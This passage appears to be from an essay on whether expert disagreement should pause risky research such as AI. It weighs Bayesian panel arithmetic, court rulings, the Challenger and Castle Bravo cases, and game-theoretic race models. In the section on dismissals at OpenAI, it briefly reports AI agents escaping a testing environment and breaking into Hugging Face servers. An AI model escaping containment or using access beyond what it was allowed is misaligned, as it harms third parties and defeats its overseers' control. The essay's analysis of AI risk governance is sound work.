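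The experts' reliability is the hardest input to supply. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) examines how to weight experts whose competence must be estimated from their past performance, and finds that one of the standard statistical approaches yields no best rule. For extinction, there is no past performance to use. Experts on an entirely new danger might be right only 55% of the time. One alarm among ten experts would then be enough to pause research once R passed about 490, but above about 740 research would be paused even if all ten said it was safe. Weak expertise therefore justifies more caution, but mainly because the experts' reassurance is weak evidence. A lone dissenter would decide the outcome only between those two values of R, which is still a narrow range.

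### When experts make the same mistake

All these figures assume that experts make mistakes independently, but experts have often read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories. If nine of them call a project safe because they all trust one calculation, they supply one piece of evidence rather than nine. A single alarm based on separate work then cancels it out, and the chance of danger stays at 1% instead of falling to 1 in 87,000. A lone dissenter in this situation deserves a great deal of attention.

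The same is true of alarms. If six experts are worried because of the same paper, and the other four each have a separate reason to think the work is safe, the panel counts as one alarm against four all-clears. The chance of danger is then about 1 in 1,260, and when R is 99 the research should go ahead even though most of the experts oppose it.

Even a small chance of a shared blind spot can greatly increase the risk that remains when every expert calls a project safe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all ten experts would call it safe whatever the truth, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty measurement. Ten all-clears then leave a risk of about 1 in 380 instead of 1 in 474,000. If one of the ten raised an alarm instead, the risk would be only 1 in 87,000, because the alarm would show that the blind spot had not misled everybody. Under the disagreement standard, officials would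 stop the research in the safer of these two cases and let it continue in the more dangerous one. The example is artificial, but it shows that the risk can be higher when experts all call a project safe than when they disagree.

### How the law filters dissent

Courts and regulators have long had to deal with minority scientific opinion, mostly in disputes about much smaller dangers. In 2000 the European Commission issued guidelines on the precautionary principle, partly to stop governments from using it as disguised protectionism. Under the guidelines, officials should take account of a scientific minority's views as long as its credibility and reputation are recognised. They must start from the most complete scientific evaluation possible, and may respond with a research programme or a public warning rather than a ban.

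The World Trade Organization (WTO) had faced the question two years earlier. Europe had banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban under a treaty that requires such measures to be based on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the assessment could include minority views. It said that responsible governments may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", especially when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent.

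Europe still lost. One expert, George Lucier, had estimated that one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body noted that if this was realistic, up to 371 people in the European Union might get cancer. But Lucier had not studied hormone residues in such meat, and the studies that had found the meat safe if farmers followed good practice. The Appellate Body held that his "single divergent opinion" could not outweigh those studies. Europe also argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones. The Appellate Body agreed that this risk could count, but found that Europe had never properly assessed it.

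Percy Bridgman warned in 1946 that a bomb might ignite the sea, but he would probably have failed this test because he admitted knowing little nuclear physics. Adrian Kent would probably have passed, because he had worked through the safety calculations for the Brookhaven collider in detail. The test is less fair to someone who warns of a completely new danger, because there may be no specific studies to cite. The test also only permits governments to act on minority opinion, whereas the disagreement standard would require them to.

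A case about fishing comes closer to that standard. In *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered a Japanese research programme that caught tuna to find out how well the stock could recover. Japan said the programme posed no further threat to the stock and was necessary for a reliable estimate. Australia and New Zealand said it could endanger the stock's existence. The judges admitted they could not conclusively assess the evidence, but thought the countries should "act with prudence and caution". By 20 votes to 2, they barred each country from experimental fishing unless the others agreed or the catch counted against its annual quota.

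The judges therefore restricted research without deciding which scientists were right. But all three countries accepted that the stock was at its lowest level in history, so the judges had an agreed fact to rely on as well as a disagreement. The restriction was also mild. Japan could still catch 6,065 tonnes a year and use any of it for research, and the order was meant to last only until an arbitral tribunal ruled.

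In a case before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2010), a German citizen living in Zurich wanted the government to make CERN limit the energy of the Large Hadron Collider until experiments had disproved the warnings about black holes. She said that in the worst case, the Earth had less than five years left.

The judges started from principles much like hers. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and science must be able to rule out an apocalyptic harm for practical purposes. If such a harm is a comprehensible possibility that scientists are discussing, or that experts cannot fully exclude, a state taking part in the research must withdraw. On its own, that rule comes very close to the disagreement standard.

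Yet the judges refused to hear the complaint. The collider's critics claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain premises that most of the scientists who had looked into the matter rejected. The state did not have to disprove isolated warnings. The judges reasoned that if an unrefuted theory were enough to cast doubt on an official assessment, nobody could run experiments, because physicists constantly disagree. Citizens of a scientific society have to live with the uncertainty that remains at the limits of knowledge.

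Probably the best available definition of a "credible" objection is one that includes an argument that the research is dangerous, not just a complaint that nobody has proved it safe. This definition excludes most cranks without counting how many experts take each side. But somebody still has to apply it, and the court left that to the government, which helped fund CERN and so was judging its own project.

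Few of these filters would remove the dissent over AI. Many of the people who are worried have studied the specific question for years and can describe how the disaster might happen. In the 2023 survey, more than a third of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. So although the fear of a veto by one eccentric is a good objection to using the disagreement standard as a general rule, it is a poor objection to a pause on AI.

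### Dangers too unlikely to count

Setting a minimum probability of harm could also keep the standard from stopping everything. Swedish fishermen once complained that applying the precautionary principle to fisheries would mean nobody could fish. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) reply that the principle can require a certain standard of evidence, or include a de minimis threshold, a probability below which officials ignore a risk. They imagine a food additive with a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of giving someone cancer over a 70-year life. Officials can ignore that risk without knowing its exact probability, as long as they know it is below the threshold. Sandin and colleagues expect supporters of precaution to choose a lower threshold than other people would.

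Some advisers to regulators have proposed ignoring any risk too small to detect scientifically. That might work for a food additive, but it would be useless for extinction, because nobody can detect the risk of extinction in past data, however large it is. A numerical threshold that looks ordinary can also be too lax, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

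Hopster (2021) argues in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that officials should first ask whether there are good grounds for taking a danger seriously. Only if there are should they accept weaker evidence because the harm would be so great. Otherwise, a sufficiently horrible story would need no evidence at all. Conspiracy theorists have said that 5G phone networks will cause terrible illness, but there seems to be no credible scientific basis for this, so the size of the feared harm does not matter. Mirror bacteria are a clear example of a danger to take seriously, because biologists can explain how immune systems might fail to recognise them. Hopster accepts that the boundary between dangers that meet this standard and those that don't is vague, but thinks there are clear cases on both sides.

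Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, think it is harder than this to let the stakes determine how much evidence is required. If the requirement is the same whatever the harm, precaution has no way to treat catastrophes as special. If the requirement falls as the harm grows, somebody has to decide how bad the harm is, and people disagree. The extinction of a species of salmon is a disaster to a regulator but may not be to a construction company. In 2012, the discovery of a spider believed extinct held up $15 million of work on a Texas road project for several weeks. Accepting anyone's view that a harm is severe would be "far too sensitive", because almost any harm will seem severe to somebody.

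Human extinction mostly avoids this problem, since the regulator and the company would both die, but Carter and Peterson's other puzzle fully applies to it. Suppose you know for certain that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out a species, and you have weak evidence that another has an 80% chance. It isn't obvious which you have more reason to restrict. Experts who disagree about extinction often present officials with the same choice between a well-supported low estimate and a speculative high one. An official could calculate an overall probability, as Ord and colleagues do when a safety argument may be wrong, but many people turn to precaution because they distrust such figures.

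Setting a threshold also leaves room for dispute, because experts could still disagree about whether the risk exceeds it. If one expert puts the risk at 2% and another at one in a billion, their estimates fall on either side of any threshold a government is likely to choose. Officials would still have to decide how many experts must put the risk above the threshold before pausing research.

The usual objection to thresholds is that ignored risks add up. If a government ignores every risk below 1 in a million, and laboratories run a thousand experiments just under that limit, the total risk is close to 1 in 1,000. After a million such experiments, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. A laboratory could also split a project with a 1-in-100,000 risk into twenty parts, each with a risk of 1 in 2 million, which is below the limit.

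The obvious remedy is for a government to limit the total risk of extinction it would accept from all research in a decade and make each project use up part of that allowance. This would prevent both problems, but it would need the kind of estimates that experts dispute, and other countries would have their own allowances. An expected value test needs no threshold, because a thousand tiny risks count for a thousand times as much as one. A plausibility test also handles large numbers of projects better than a numerical cutoff does, since far-fetched stories don't become likelier when there are more of them, as long as officials are right about which ones are far-fetched.

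### Why medicine treats disagreement as a reason to go ahead

In medicine, expert disagreement helps justify an experiment. Doctors may assign patients at random to one of two treatments when the profession is honestly divided over which is better, a condition the philosopher Benjamin Freedman named clinical equipoise in 1987. If doctors already knew the answer, they would be wrong to give half the patients the worse treatment. They also use the trial to settle the disagreement. By analogy, experts who cannot agree on whether a technology is dangerous should try it to find out.

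Equipoise depends on the views of the profession as a whole, so a lone dissenter can't veto a medical trial either. A doctor who prefers one treatment can still enrol patients if respected colleagues prefer the other.

Patients in a clinical trial have heard about the risks and agreed to take part. They can leave, the danger is mostly theirs alone, and a committee can stop the trial if too many of them die. By contrast, research that might cause extinction endangers everyone alive. Almost none of them have been asked, none can withdraw, and if the research does cause extinction, nobody will be left to use the results.

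Medicine allows some research without consent. Doctors can sometimes test emergency treatments on unconscious patients, for instance after a cardiac arrest, but those patients are already in grave danger and may benefit directly. Bostrom suggests that all of humanity is in a similar position when he compares superintelligence to a risky heart operation. But most people are not dying, and a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life.

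People do accept many risks collectively, through governments that license power stations and let aircraft fly over their houses. The German judges had something similar in mind when they said that all citizens must bear the uncertainty that science leaves. Collective acceptance is a reasonable substitute for individual consent when the people in danger can vote out whoever approved the risk. Twenty countries ran CERN at the time of the ruling, but a black hole would also have endangered people in other countries, who could not vote those governments out.

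## Would the standard let too much research through?

A rule based only on disagreement could allow a dangerous project and stop a far safer one. If all ten members of the hypothetical panel put the chance of extinction at 5%, they agree, so the disagreement standard gives no reason to stop. Yet with the panel's usual stakes of +1 and −99, the expected value of going ahead is 0.95 − 4.95 = −4. If five members instead say zero and five say one in a million, the rule would stop the project because they disagree, even though the expected value of going ahead is almost exactly +1.

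Such a rule could also end a pause just as the estimated risk rises. Suppose half the panel says 0.1% and half says 5%, and a government pauses the work. A year later, a new finding persuades the first half to raise their estimate to 5%. The average estimate has roughly doubled, from 2.55% to 5%, but the rule would end the pause because the experts no longer disagree.

Defenders can fairly reply that disagreement is enough for a pause but not required for one, and that a second rule could cover research that experts agree is dangerous. But that rule would have to specify how much risk is too much. A government could then apply the same limit when experts disagree, by combining their estimates, and it isn't clear what the disagreement standard would add.

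### Experts who agree and are wrong

Experts can also agree on a figure that turns out to be badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, the largest bomb it has ever exploded, at Bikini Atoll. The yield was 15 megatons, two and a half to three times the prediction. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons, and the think tank Brookings gives it as 5 to 6.

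The usual range of 4 to 8 megatons, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive also gives, would make the result almost double the highest yield the designers thought possible. But an official history, Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), reports that the designers had calculated an upper limit as large as 15 megatons and sent it to the test's scientific leaders on 18 February, eleven days before the explosion. The designers called it a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so they may have wanted to defend their institutions. However, the two historians cite a dated message, which seems better evidence than the usual story.

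They also reject the belief that Bravo's extra power caused the fallout that overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud almost as high and wide as Bravo's, so they conclude that a bomb of the expected size would have contaminated the same atolls. They argue that the more harmful mistake was in predicting where the fallout would land. The planners marked out a danger zone 30 degrees wide and 500 miles long, which was not allowed to include inhabited islands, but fallout reached three inhabited atolls within hours.

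The task force planned for the highest possible yield when protecting people and for the most likely yield when protecting equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away for a yield above 15 megatons, which may have saved their crews. Officials who compared only the experts' best estimates would have missed this uncertainty, because two experts can both expect 6 megatons even if one thinks 15 is possible and the other thinks it very unlikely.

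### Disagreement that never reached the top

Sometimes experts disagree and the people in charge never hear about it. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given launch at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates for the main engines alone also varied with who gave them.

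| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The 24 safe shuttle flights before the accident were weak evidence of safety. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100 on each flight, a run of 24 safe flights would still have had a probability of 79%. Managers nevertheless took past flights as proof of safety, even when the rubber seals in the boosters came back damaged. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a seal by a third of its radius. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because a test seal had failed only when cut by a full radius. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning. NASA eventually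 flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

The engineers who warned against the launch the night before worked for Thiokol, which made the boosters. As Price recounts, their managers at first agreed and formally recommended a delay. NASA officials on a conference call were scornful, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted them to wait until April. The managers reversed their advice only after that.

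The officials who made the final decision knew almost none of this. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that they had not heard about Thiokol's original written advice against launching below 53°F (12°C), or that the engineers still objected after their managers changed their minds. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Even if the disagreement standard had been in force, these officials could not have acted on a disagreement they did not know about.

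### The dismissals at OpenAI

People disagree about whether experts inside AI companies can speak freely. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the testing organisation METR to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

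Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in an open letter on 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They worried that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

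OpenAI disputes this. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct, but Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) notes that the company disclosed no specific reasons and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

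Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the only detailed account comes from the people who lost their jobs. Their letter is also about outside audits and the monitoring of AI systems, not the chance of extinction. Some dissent at OpenAI is visible. According to the letter, 394 employees petitioned the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. But if employees don't know what their colleagues did wrong, some will probably say less than they believe, even if the dismissals were justified.

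Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind had made a similar complaint in 2024. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AI that matches human abilities. He suspected that others who had resigned also thought the company was not ready for such systems. If so, a survey of the remaining staff would have found more agreement than before, simply because people who disagreed had left.

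### Who chooses the experts?

Under the disagreement standard, a laboratory that wanted to proceed would gain much more from silencing dissent than it does now, even though doing so would not make the project any safer. Suppose a fifth of the experts in a large field think a project is seriously dangerous. A random panel of ten then has an 11% chance of containing no dissenters. If half the dissenters leave the field, the chance rises to 31%. If the laboratory trains so many researchers of its own that dissenters make up only 5% of the field, the chance rises to 60%. If the laboratory chooses the panel itself, it can exclude every dissenter.

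A company can also limit what the experts see. In a September 2026 letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, alleged that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit of the Hugging Face incident and provided data on only one week of it. Auditors with limited data may agree because they haven't seen the evidence they would disagree about. People who want a pause have the opposite incentive, to manufacture doubt.

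Experts also select themselves into fields, even when no one manipulates them. Few people spend a career building something they expect to be useless or deadly, or studying a catastrophe they consider impossible. The engineers who build a technology will therefore tend to give low estimates of its risk, and scholars of catastrophe will tend to give high ones. Ten engineers might all say 0.1%, and ten scholars might all say 30%. The disagreement standard would not stop the research in either case, but it would if a panel included people from both groups.

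Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk depends on an especially narrow community. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from very rich donors. Its most influential writers also share an unusual set of values, including the hope that advanced technology will let humans become something better than human. Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe includes a future that many people would not call a disaster, in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress.

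This matters less for estimates of extinction alone, since Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. But extinction is easily confused with existential catastrophe. Journalists have repeatedly reported the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

Besides criticizing the field for exaggerating danger, Cremer and Kemp think its attachment to technology makes it too reluctant to recommend stopping. Ord, for example, considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but recommends research on making it safe instead of a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp think the strong disagreement about AI shows how debatable the feared routes to extinction still are, and they do not treat disagreement as evidence of danger.

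They want many more people to help decide which risks are worth taking, partly through public deliberation. That would be a good way to choose how much risk to accept, but a government would still need experts to estimate how large the risk is.

### A limit on the risk itself

The main alternative is to limit how much risk a project may create, whether or not experts disagree about it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require each leading AI company to keep its existential risk below 1% a month. Here, existential risk means the risk of a permanent AI takeover, which, as in Gan's model, need not involve extinction. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The government would then take a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company.

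The forecasters based the 1% limit on what they thought the United States could achieve alone, not on what risk people should accept. Their example starts from the 40% risk that Gan also used, which they thought outside assessments could achieve without letting China take the lead. Divided among three companies, that is roughly 1% each per month. If all three stayed exactly at the limit, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months.

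The AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The group still thinks companies might struggle to meet the limit, because AI could advance so quickly.

Even a limit as loose as 1% would handle the opening examples correctly. Applied to a single project, it would stop research that all ten experts rated at 5% and allow research they rated between zero and one in a million. It would also keep a pause in place when new evidence convinced the optimists that the danger was real.

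But somebody still has to settle disputed estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%. With equal weights, the average is about 1.6%, and the company is over the limit. If the assessor who estimated 4% gets a weight of 10% and the others get 45% each, the average is about 0.7%, and the company may continue. The outcome depends on whoever sets the weights, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby them.

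The group admits that the estimates would be subjective, that companies would press assessors to call their systems safe, and that a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. They might count one as soon as a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, or only after a billion people have died, when governments may have lost the power to respond. The group therefore suggests starting with simpler rules. One would make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers, which auditors could check without estimating the risk.

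A limit on the average estimate also gives no protection when all the assessors make the same mistake. A government could instead apply the limit to their upper estimates, much as the Castle task force based its safety measures on the highest possible yield. This would be safer, but when a danger is poorly understood, the upper estimates may be so high that almost no research could proceed.

A limit is least useful when the people it restricts also estimate the risk. NASA's managers had a target risk of 1 in 100,000 and believed their shuttles met it. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Fortune (2026) reported in July that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A treaty proposed by the Existential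 Risk Observatory would take this judgement away from companies and require a pause when AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. The institutes' experts could still disagree about whether the risks were unacceptable.

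## What if some researchers or countries carry on?

A pause that binds only some laboratories or countries leaves the others free to take the dangerous step. If they carry on, the pause may remove very little of the risk, which the disagreement standard does not take into account.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories could each take a dangerous step, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one takes the step is

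1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%

With twenty laboratories, the chance is 88%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse: a risky act happens too often when any one of several independent parties can do it alone. In their model, everyone wants what is best for all and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the most optimistic party decides what happens. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859, thinking that a few would do little harm. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, give the more recent example of a team that synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, although other researchers might have held back for security reasons.

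A laboratory that goes ahead when most others would not is therefore probably too optimistic. Suppose half of all such steps are safe and each laboratory judges them correctly 90% of the time. If one laboratory calls a step safe and the other four call it dangerous, the odds that it is safe are 9 × (1/9)⁴, or 1 to 729. The disagreement is alarming only because most laboratories see a danger. If four called the step safe and one called it dangerous, the odds that it is safe would be 729 to 1.

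Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the curse. The parties can share their evidence and arguments, although they may still disagree afterwards, as the worried and sceptical forecasters did in 2023. If they can't talk, each can ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, where a typical error is 1, a party should go ahead only if it values the step above 0.54 with two parties, or above 1 with four. The parties can also keep their own opinions but act on the group's decision, by obeying the law or holding a majority vote. A vote among the five laboratories would cut the chance of wrongly taking the step from 41% to 0.9%. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA work until they could meet. National laws work less well against dangers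 that cross borders, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow the research.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a blog post, points out that the curse is worst for people who act on their first impression. Someone who reasons that "if nobody else will do this, they must all think it's a bad idea" will hold back. But if everyone held back for that reason, nobody could tell from this what the others thought, and each could trust their own judgement again. The stable solution is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time, about 15% of the time in the post's example, where 15 people are each right 75% of the time. By the post's formulas, this cuts the chance that a harmful act happens from 99% to about 43%. A majority vote would cut it to 1.7%, so it is still much better for people to consult each other than to reason alone.

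The reverse of the curse occurs when any one party can block a beneficial step. If five governments must all approve a treaty, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, a good treaty fails 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A rule that stops research whenever one qualified expert objects creates the same problem. It keeps the most optimistic laboratory from going ahead alone, but it lets the most pessimistic expert stop everyone. A majority vote keeps either of them from deciding for the whole group.

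Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly support deferring to the group. Much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed most of the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. A better reply in the case of extinction is that humanity survived every failure in the historical record.

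Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that institutions often deal with the curse already. For example, a chemist can send a promising malaria drug forward for further testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials should detect them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups.

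### When rivals race

The laboratories in that model all want the same thing, but rival countries also want to win. Critics of a ban on superintelligence often say that two rival countries will keep racing even if both would be better off stopping. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that whether countries keep racing depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.

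In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. If a racing country builds superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, which costs both countries C. A country that pauses can still finish first, but it moves more slowly and always finishes safely. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Suppose the countries are equally capable and the technology is fairly predictable. They each win half the time if they make the same choice, but a country that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time. Its payoff is then

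0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

The other payoffs to one country follow in the same way.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the critics have in mind. When C is 5, each country does best by copying the other, so a race is stable, and so is a mutual pause if the two trust each other. When C is 10, each country does better by pausing, even if its rival races. The first shift happens when C is about 1.6 and the second when it is about 8.9. Both thresholds are lower if winning brings a smaller advantage. If one country is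 well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

The model favors pausing because, in it, a pause removes all of the risk. If a pause removed only half the risk and sacrificed just as much speed, C would have to exceed about 3.8, instead of 1.6, before a mutual pause became stable.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, each country is deciding whether to deploy an advanced AI system and expects its rival to deploy one if it waits. Suppose the system costs 1, is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first, and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each country 200. Deploying is worth

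0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 − 1 = −12

Waiting is worth −20, because the rival then takes the prize and creates the same danger. Both countries would prefer that nobody deployed, which is worth 0, yet each deploys. If the loss from the catastrophe were 400, deploying would be worth −32 and waiting −40, so deploying would still be better by 8. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter either country, because it lowers both payoffs equally. A nuclear standoff is different, because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive.

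The main difference between the two models is that one country's pause makes a safe winner more likely in Roussel and colleagues' model but doesn't change the danger in Tan's. Tan's result also requires each country to be fairly sure that its rival will deploy. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice if there is more than a 40% chance that the rival will wait too.

Tan proposes sharing the prize so that coming second is less frightening. In the example, the loser would need about 44% of it for neither side to want to go first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the prize is smaller than it looks. They think advanced AI carries several independent catastrophic risks, and that solving alignment would remove only one. In their view, a winner who controlled its AI might still be unable to use its power safely.

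### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Roussel and colleagues leave countries' differing beliefs about the risk to later work, but their formulas can show what would happen. Suppose each country makes its own estimate of the risk from racing, racing brings the same speed advantage as before, and C is 99, the loss used for the hypothetical panel. Whatever its rival does, a country will race if it puts the risk below about 0.4% and pause if it puts the risk above about 1.7%. If its estimate is in between, it will copy its rival.

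The unilateralist's curse can affect governments as well as laboratories. If one government believes the panel's lowest estimate, 0.1%, and its rival believes the next lowest, 2%, the first races while the second pauses, and the first wins 82% of the time. If the true risk is 2%, the cautious government's pause reduces it only to about 1.6%.

A country may also believe that it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe in Tan's example, while its rival's has a 10% chance. Deploying is then worth −1.5 and waiting is still worth −20, so the advantage of going first rises from 8 to 18.5. This advantage grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of extinction can have the strongest reason to hurry. Both countries can believe they are the more careful one, though at most one can be right. Tan thinks the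 heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work this way.

### How long can a leader pause alone?

Li Gan (2026), whose model of a single laboratory appeared earlier, extends it to two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and that 81% of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas. That help fades as the gap closes, so the leader can pause alone for 12 months before the follower catches up.

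How much safer this makes the world depends on what happens after the first country builds AI that is better than human scientists in every field. That country might use the AI to end the danger from its rival, or the danger might continue until the rival builds such AI too.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | If the danger lasts until both finish |
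|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the more hopeful case, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 27%, hardly better than the leader's pause alone. Its main advantage is that it can last longer, and a 36-month pause lowers the risk to 2.3%. In the less hopeful case, even two years of restraint by both sides leaves a very high risk, mainly because the follower does less safety research.

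Slowing down at the wrong time can also backfire. In Gan's scenario, a monthly limit on risk that applies only to the leader raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up, building an equally dangerous system.

A mutual pause must also survive the temptation to cheat. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from a race, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival fails to answer, and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to remove the temptation, because

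0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme can catch up faster the later it starts. After two years, the follower would need 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12, and inspectors would have to work much harder to detect a secret programme in time. By month 19, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to nearly month 32, and doubling it means the agreement never starts. Even at the original cost, the agreement never starts if the follower has as much computing power as the leader.

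These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on inspectors never raising a false alarm. The payoffs also reflect a less dangerous race than the one in Gan's own scenario, where the risk is 80%. At that risk, a leader who discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so the threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause would make the threat believable after about six months, and the agreement would then last only until month 10. Governments that are very afraid of a race may therefore find it harder to enforce a pause.

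Companies in the same country face a similar problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares three competing laboratories with and without a common limit on the computing power they use to build stronger AI. With the limit, the race in Gan's earlier scenario lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

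### What companies and governments did in 2026

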